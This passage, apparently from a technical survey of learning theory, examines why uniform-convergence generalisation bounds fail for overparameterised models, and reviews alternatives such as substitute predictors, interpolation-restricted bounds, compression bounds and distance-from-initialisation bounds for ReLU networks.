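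Nagarajan and Kolter note that their results do not rule out success with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. But weight decay would change very little in the linear example. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so all training examples affect the solution almost equally, and the minimiser of the penalised logistic loss is close to a multiple of the same w for any penalty strength. Shrinking w does not change its predictions on the mirrored sample. To help, a regulariser would have to suppress the noise weights relative to the signal weight.

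Most forms of smoothing fail for similar reasons. Averaging over Gaussian input noise leaves a linear predictor unchanged. A narrow ramp loss with rounded corners still equals 0 at a margin of 4 and 1 at a margin of −28. Widening the ramp does not help either, since Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no width gives a guarantee below 1/2 with the required confidence.

They also consider PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network without noise. One standard approach adds terms for the change in loss when the noise is removed, and its bound cannot fall below about 0.22 in the linear example, however small the true generalisation gap is. Another uses the margin to absorb the noise, and its bound stays close to 1.

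### Does the bound need both directions?

The predictor does well on new data and badly on the mirrored sample, whereas a useful guarantee only has to rule out predictors that do well on the training sample and badly on new data. In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, Bartlett and Long (2020) object that the example therefore concerns guarantees of poor accuracy rather than good accuracy. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques are two-sided and hard to make one-sided.

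A one-sided bound for the class H is trivially small because every member has a low test error, but choosing H for this reason assumes what the bound was supposed to show. A practical bound uses a larger class, defined by something measurable such as norm and margin, and in the linear example that class contains bad predictors. One of them is w with its signal weight set to zero. It still classifies every training example correctly, with a margin of about 32, but is no better than chance on new data. Its ratio of margin to weight length is 94% of the ratio for w. A one-sided bound that is inversely proportional to this ratio must be at least 1/2 for the predictor without the signal weight, and hence at least 0.47 for w.

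*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) proves this weakness formally in one linear and one non-linear setting. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum has almost no test loss, but a classifier with half the maximum margin may fail badly. Classical margin bounds change only by a constant factor when the margin halves, so they cannot distinguish these two cases. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the paper proves that one-sided uniform convergence also fails for the near-maximum-margin classifiers. This answers much of Bartlett and Long's objection, although in specially constructed settings.

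### Bounding a substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the trained predictor may belong to no suitable class, and apply uniform convergence to a substitute. If h is the trained predictor and Q the substitute, the expected gap of h is the sum of three expected differences:

- the test loss of h minus the test loss of Q;
- the test loss of Q minus the training loss of Q;
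- the training loss of Q minus the training loss of h.

Only the middle difference needs uniform convergence. A good substitute depends less on the training data but fits it somewhat less well.

Their simplest example resembles the mirrored sample. The inputs are random strings of 61 bits, and the label records whether most of the bits are ones. The learner misclassifies only the opposites of its training inputs, which are the same strings with every bit reversed. With 1,000 training examples, its test error is below 10⁻¹⁵, but the two-sided uniform bound is almost 1, because the opposites form an equally likely sample and the learner misclassifies all of them.

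The substitute averages the learner's predictions over random replacements for the first 20 bits of each training input. It errs on a given opposite with probability about one in a million. Negrea and colleagues use Massart's lemma to bound the gap over all possible substitutes, and with these numbers their final guarantee for the original learner is about 0.01.

They warn that discarding too much makes the argument circular. If Q no longer depends on the training data, its gap is zero on average, but bounding its training loss is then the same problem as bounding the test loss. This would happen in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example if one averaged over all the noise vectors, since the signal weight is the same for every sample.

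Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression with more dimensions than examples, where the smallest-norm exact fit can have a test loss close to the noise variance σ². They prove that any two-sided uniform bound for typical fits of this kind exceeds 1.5σ². They then substitute the fit that the same method would produce from noiseless labels, and show that its uniform gap vanishes under suitable conditions on the inputs. They strengthened these conditions after Alexander Tsigler found an error in the original version. This explains why the exact fit succeeds, but it gives no certificate for an actual data set, because nobody observes the noiseless labels.

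### Only the predictors that fit the data

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, instead keep the trained predictor but propose taking the maximum gap between expected and training loss only over predictors of limited norm that fit the current sample exactly. The predictor trained on S misclassifies every point in the mirrored sample, so it is excluded when the mirrored sample is the training set. In a noisy regression problem, they show that this restricted version can explain why the smallest-norm exact fit approaches the best possible loss, whereas ordinary uniform convergence cannot, even for a class chosen with full knowledge of the algorithm and distribution.

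Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. Up to a factor that tends to 1, every exact fit with norm at most B satisfies

test loss ≤ B²s/n,

where s is the total variance of the inputs. The later bounds based on the Moreau envelope extend this result to other losses and to predictors with some training error.

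The earlier simulation with 600 examples showed that this bound can come close to the best possible loss when the inputs have many weak directions. More generally, if the weak directions have total variance s′, Koehler and colleagues show that an exact fit exists with a norm of about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/s′), where w* is the true weight vector. They also show that s′ can replace s in the bound. The test loss of the smallest-norm fit is therefore at most about

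(σ + ‖w*‖·√(s′/n))².

This approaches σ², the best possible loss, as ‖w*‖²s′/n shrinks. The formula omits correction terms, whose constants can be as large as 66 in the proof. Unlike the argument with a substitute, this one explains the good result by the small norm, and it also covers exact fits whose norm is slightly above the minimum.

The bound B²s/n is informative even for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, although its inputs are not exactly Gaussian. Dividing w by 36 makes it fit the ±1 training labels almost exactly, and the bound on its squared loss is about 0.89, compared with a loss of 1 for always predicting zero. The true squared loss is about 0.79, because the score on a new example has magnitude only 4/36. The restricted bound is therefore nearly tight for the squared loss, but it cannot show that the predictor almost always gets the sign right.

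Koehler and colleagues leave non-Gaussian inputs open and describe the extension to deep networks as a challenge.

### Bounds computed from the predictor alone

Bartlett and Long prove that generalisation bounds can fail even when they are not derived from uniform convergence. Their result covers bounds on the excess risk of the smallest-norm exact fit that depend only on the predictor, n and δ, hold for a broad set of distributions, and do not worsen sharply as n grows. For suitable Gaussian inputs, the true excess risk falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but for most values of n any such bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

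The proof compares two situations that produce the same predictors. In one, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so new inputs never coincide with training inputs and fitting the noise does little harm. In the other, all inputs come from a finite list whose length is proportional to n. If the list has n entries, about 37% of them appear exactly once in the training sample. The predictor reproduces the noisy labels of those entries, which doubles its expected loss on them, and the same entries recur in new data. Averaging the labels of repeated inputs makes a sample from the finite list look like a sample from a continuous distribution. A bound that depends only on the predictor has to be large enough for the finite list, so it is too large for the continuous case.

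Koehler and colleagues point out that this does not contradict their theorem, because the excluded bounds may not use the training error. In the finite list, the same input can appear with two different noisy labels, and then no predictor fits the sample exactly.

### Compression instead of class size

Some recent theory avoids uniform convergence altogether. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) cites Nagarajan and Kolter for the insufficiency of uniform convergence, and expresses the expected generalisation gap in terms of the influence of training examples on themselves. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) examines when algorithmic stability (changing one training example barely changes the predictor) can explain good generalisation.

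Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older tools already suffice. Wilson agrees that Rademacher complexity does not explain why overparameterised networks generalise, because it penalises the size of the whole class. PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds instead allow any class, together with a preference for some predictors over others. For losses between 0 and 1, the countable version is

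test loss ≤ training loss + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where P(h) is a probability assigned to predictor h before seeing the data. If a compressed file of C bits describes h, one can choose P so that ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. The number of parameters matters only through the size of the file. For n = 50,000, keeping the square root below 0.15 requires a file of about 400 bytes. Such compression is possible in some cases: Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

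The mirrored-sample argument also applies to these bounds. Their proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each predictor, and the inequality holds equally well whether training error is above or below test error. In the linear example, the bound for a typical trained predictor must therefore be close to 1, so any code needs nearly three bits per training example to describe that predictor. Removing the noise weights would shorten the description, but the guarantee would then cover a different predictor. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression and added noise may have produced good bounds for modified networks this way, by suppressing the part of the weights that memorises the training sample. Whether Wilson's explanation covers a given network thus depends on whether the trained network itself compresses well, which one can measure.

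## Bounds based on distance from initialisation

The random initial weights are chosen before training, so a class of networks centred on them does not depend on the training data. The size of this class depends on how far training moves the weights, and that distance may be much smaller than the norm of the weights.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes the score f(x) = u₁φ(w₁·x) + … + u_mφ(w_m·x), where we assume the input x has length 1 in d dimensions. Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme, gives the hidden weights variance 2/d and the output weights variance 2/m. The matrix W of hidden weights then starts at a W₀ with Frobenius norm about √(2m), or 724 at m = 262,144. But the gradient of the score with respect to W has length about 1 at any width, because roughly half the units are active and the squares of their output weights sum to about 1. Moving W a distance of 1 along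 this gradient therefore changes the score by about 1, even though each weight in a wide network changes only slightly.

In *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found that the distance between the starting weights and those reached by stochastic gradient descent did not depend on the network's width. This distance can still grow with the amount of training data, as it did in their later MNIST measurements.

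### One limit for each hidden unit

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained networks of this kind on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, at widths from 8 to 32,768 and without weight decay or dropout. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but test error kept falling well beyond that width. The Frobenius norm of the hidden weights eventually rose with width, so a bound based on it would loosen even as test error fell. The distance from initialisation, ‖W − W₀‖_F, decreased with width. In narrow networks, a unit's trained weights were almost perpendicular to its initial weights, while in wide networks the two pointed in nearly the same direction.

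Their bound adds up the complexity of individual units instead of whole layers. Each unit has one limit on its output weight and another on the distance its input weights move. For a ramp loss of width γ and inputs of length at most b, the complexity term is of order

‖u‖·(b·‖W − W₀‖_F + s₀)/(γ√n),

where s₀ is the root-mean-square length of W₀x over the training inputs.

Using the trained network's own values requires a grid of possible limits, as for the radius of a linear predictor. But here there are 2m limits, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with m, and the logarithm of that number adds a term of order √(m/n) to the bound. At n = 50,000 and m = 32,768, √(m/n) is 0.81, even without constants and logarithmic factors, and it exceeds 1 when the width m is greater than the number of examples n.

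A second theorem removes the extra term but replaces each of the two norms with roughly √m times the largest contribution from any one unit. If all units move equally far, the replacement for ‖W − W₀‖_F is larger by only a constant factor. If only one unit moves, it is about √m/e times as large, where e ≈ 2.718.

With all constants included, the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues was the only one in their comparison that fell steadily as the networks got wider, but it was still vacuous by a wide margin.

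### The path norm of the movement

Lei and Xie measure the movement of the hidden layer by

κ = |u₁|·‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |u_m|·‖w_m − w_m⁰‖,

where wⱼ⁰ is the starting value of wⱼ. This is a path norm measured from the starting weights instead of from zero. It has a direct meaning: if φ has Lipschitz constant 1, the movement of the hidden layer changes the score on an input of length b by at most κb.

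Consider the class of networks with ‖u‖ ≤ A and ‖W − W₀‖_F ≤ B, and let κ now stand for the largest path norm in the class. For any activation with Lipschitz constant 1 (Magen and Shamir's earlier bound needed a smooth one), Lei and Xie prove that

R ≤ A·a₀/√n + κ·((2 + √5)·b + c·s)/√n.

Here a₀ is the root-mean-square length of the vector of hidden activations at initialisation, and s ≤ b is the largest root-mean-square value of the inputs along any one direction. The factor c grows like √(ln m), from about 8 at 64 units to about 12 at 262,144 units.

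The proof separates units by how far they moved.

1. Each unit's output is its starting output plus a change. The starting outputs are fixed features, so the argument for linear predictors gives the first term, A·a₀/√n.
2. For a ReLU network that starts at zero, one could now move the length of wⱼ outside φ. This does not work for changes from a non-zero start. Lei and Xie instead choose a small distance r and treat units that moved less than r separately from the rest.
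3. The units that moved less than r contribute at most √5·A·b·r·√(m/n). Setting r = κ/(A√m) turns this into √5·κ·b/√n.
4. For each remaining unit, they divide the change in output by the distance moved. The weights on these rescaled changes sum to at most κ, so the total is at most κ times the best correlation that any one of them achieves with the random signs.
5. They sort the distances into ranges, from r to 2r, from 2r to 4r and so on up to B. Within a range, the distance varies by a factor of at most 2, and the contraction lemma gives a complexity of at most 2b/√n for one unit.
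6. Taking the maximum over all units and ranges adds a term that depends on the logarithm of their number, much as in Massart's lemma. This is the term with c.

After training, the grid of limits needs only three numbers (for A, B and κ), regardless of the network's width, so the leftover √(m/n) term disappears.

### When a single unit moves

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the path norm κ is at most ‖u‖·‖W − W₀‖_F, the product of Frobenius norms in the earlier bound, and it can be much smaller. In Lei and Xie's example, every output weight is 1/√m and training moves only one unit, by a distance a. The product of norms is then a, but κ is a/√m, which is 512 times smaller at m = 262,144.

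Ordinary training is unlikely to gain this much. The first gradient step moves each unit in proportion to the size of its output weight, apart from differences in which inputs activate it. When movement is exactly proportional to the output weights, the path norm equals the product of norms. Neyshabur and colleagues also observed that training usually changes most of the hidden units.

Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for one-output ReLU networks. Let r₀ be the smallest length of any unit's starting weights. If B is at least r₀ and all inputs have length b, then

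R ≥ A·(B − r₀)·b/(4√2·√n) + A·a₀/(2√2·√n).

The first part comes from putting all the output weight on the unit with the smallest starting weights, whose weights can reach any vector of length up to B − r₀. A single ReLU unit has at least half the complexity of a linear predictor of the same norm, because t = φ(t) − φ(−t). The second part comes from leaving the hidden weights at their starting values and varying only u. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to constants and a logarithm when B is well above r₀. With starting weights of variance 2/d and d = 1,024, r₀ is about 1.3, so the first part gives no information about networks whose hidden weights move less than that in total.

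### A bound below one

Lei and Xie calculated their bound, including all constants, for distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units on MNIST, and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds. The largest network had about 20,000 weights per training image. Their bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, and none of the earlier bounds they calculated did.

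This improves on the norm-based bounds for deep networks, which can run into the billions. It also applies to the trained network itself, unlike Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bounds. Because the Rademacher theorem limits the gap in both directions, a value below 1 means that these networks cannot be almost perfectly accurate on new data and still fail completely on a typical mirrored sample.

But a bound below 1 is a weak result for a task with two classes, since always answering "1" gives an error rate of 48% on the MNIST digits. A guarantee on the error rate must also include the training ramp loss, which may be substantial because training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. Early stopping also helps keep the path norm small, so the bound might not stay below 1 for networks trained to fit the data closely.

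The formula cannot give a value close to zero at these sample sizes, because it uses κ + 1 in place of κ, to allow for the grid, and includes a sampling term. Even if no weight moved, it would give at least 0.12 for the digits and 0.14 for the CIFAR-10 classes, with δ = 0.05. For comparison, holding back 2,000 images and applying Hoeffding's inequality would limit the gap on those images to 0.027. Lei and Xie compare their bound with other bounds, not with the networks' test error.

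The dependence on width also varies with the scale of the starting weights, which affects a₀. Lei and Xie write that the starting term does not increase with width under Kaiming initialisation. This is true of the version that gives the hidden weights variance 2/m, but with variance 2/d, a₀ grows like √(m/d). The table shows the difference for the digits task, assuming κ = 1, ‖W − W₀‖_F = 1 and ‖u‖ = √2. The movement column uses s = 1, the largest possible value.

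| Width m | Movement term, at most | Starting term, variance 2/m | Starting term, variance 2/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 262,144 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

The sampling term adds 0.06 in each row, so at the largest width the total is at most 0.66 in one version and 1.30 in the other. A sharper proof could improve the constants but not remove the growth, since the lower bound also contains a₀.

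### Penalising the distance

Since the bound rises with κ, an obvious regulariser is λ(‖W − W₀‖_F² + ‖u‖²), which is weight decay with the hidden-layer weights measured from their initial values. By the same argument as for weight decay, any solution at least as good as W = W₀ with u = 0 has a path norm of at most ln 2/(2λ). At λ = 0.0005 this limit is 693, the same as ordinary weight decay puts on the product of norms at depth 2. The penalty therefore gives no better guarantee before training than weight decay does, and any benefit would have to come from the path norm measured after training.

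At n = 13,007 and the largest width, lowering that measured value by 1 would lower the bound by between 0.07 and 0.28, depending on s. Lei and Xie trained without such a penalty, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would narrow the actual gap. It might not, because training already keeps the weights near their starting values, and a penalty that shrank the margins along with the path norm would bring no benefit. The Frobenius distance from the starting weights also did badly in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues when only weight decay or only dropout varied, although this evidence is indirect because it comes from deep convolutional networks and a different norm. A proper test would measure the path norm, the margins and the gap together, with and without the penalty.

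### Deeper networks

The bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Lei and Xie cover only networks with one hidden layer. Their proofs treat the hidden units' outputs at initialisation as fixed features, but in a deeper network, changing one layer's weights changes the inputs to the next layer. The spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues works at any depth and can measure part of its complexity from the initial weights, but it includes the product of the spectral norms of the full weight matrices.

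Li and colleagues avoid this for gradient descent on deep ReLU classifiers by making the network so wide that its output is almost linear in the weights near initialisation. Their rate of D⁶/(nγ²), where γ is the margin that the neural tangent kernel achieves, depends on distance in three ways.

1. They pick a reference network near the start that has a low training loss, and prove that gradient descent never strays far from it. After T steps, a suitable reference lies at a distance of 2·ln T/γ from the start, so the trained weights are also within a distance of order 1/γ, up to logarithms.
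2. The networks within a given distance of the reference have a Rademacher complexity of order distance/√n, again up to logarithms. Depth and width do not appear explicitly. An earlier bound of this type had a factor of either 4^D·√m or D^(3/2).
3. The logistic loss is smooth, so the optimistic rate of Srebro and colleagues replaces this complexity with its square, which falls like 1/n.

The bound still depends on the depth D through the largest loss that any network in the region can have. Li and colleagues limit this loss by proving that scores near initialisation change by at most about D² times the distance moved. Earlier proofs bounded the error layer by layer, which gave a factor exponential in D. Li and colleagues instead start by proving the result on a finite grid of inputs. The grid's size is exponential in D, but it affects the required width only through its logarithm.

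Both results assume an enormous width. A width of order D¹⁶/γ⁸ is enough for the result on training loss, but the theorem on test loss needs a width n³d times larger. With D = 10, γ = 1, n = 50,000 and d = 1,024, the width needed for the test loss theorem is about 10³³ units per layer.

Li and colleagues tested the predicted rate only on networks with one hidden layer of 128 units. They used a rescaled version of the task on which Wei and colleagues showed a benefit from weight decay. Two of the d input coordinates determine the label, and the other d − 2 are random signs. On this task γ is of order 1/d, so the theorem predicts a test error of order d²/n. The measured error was about 0.15·d²/n. The experiment supports the predicted dependence on n and d but does not test the dependence on depth.

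Staying near the starting weights can increase the number of examples a network needs. On the same task, Wei and colleagues' weakly penalised network needs a number proportional only to d. To reach that solution, training has to concentrate the hidden weights on the two informative coordinates, which may move them far from their starting values.
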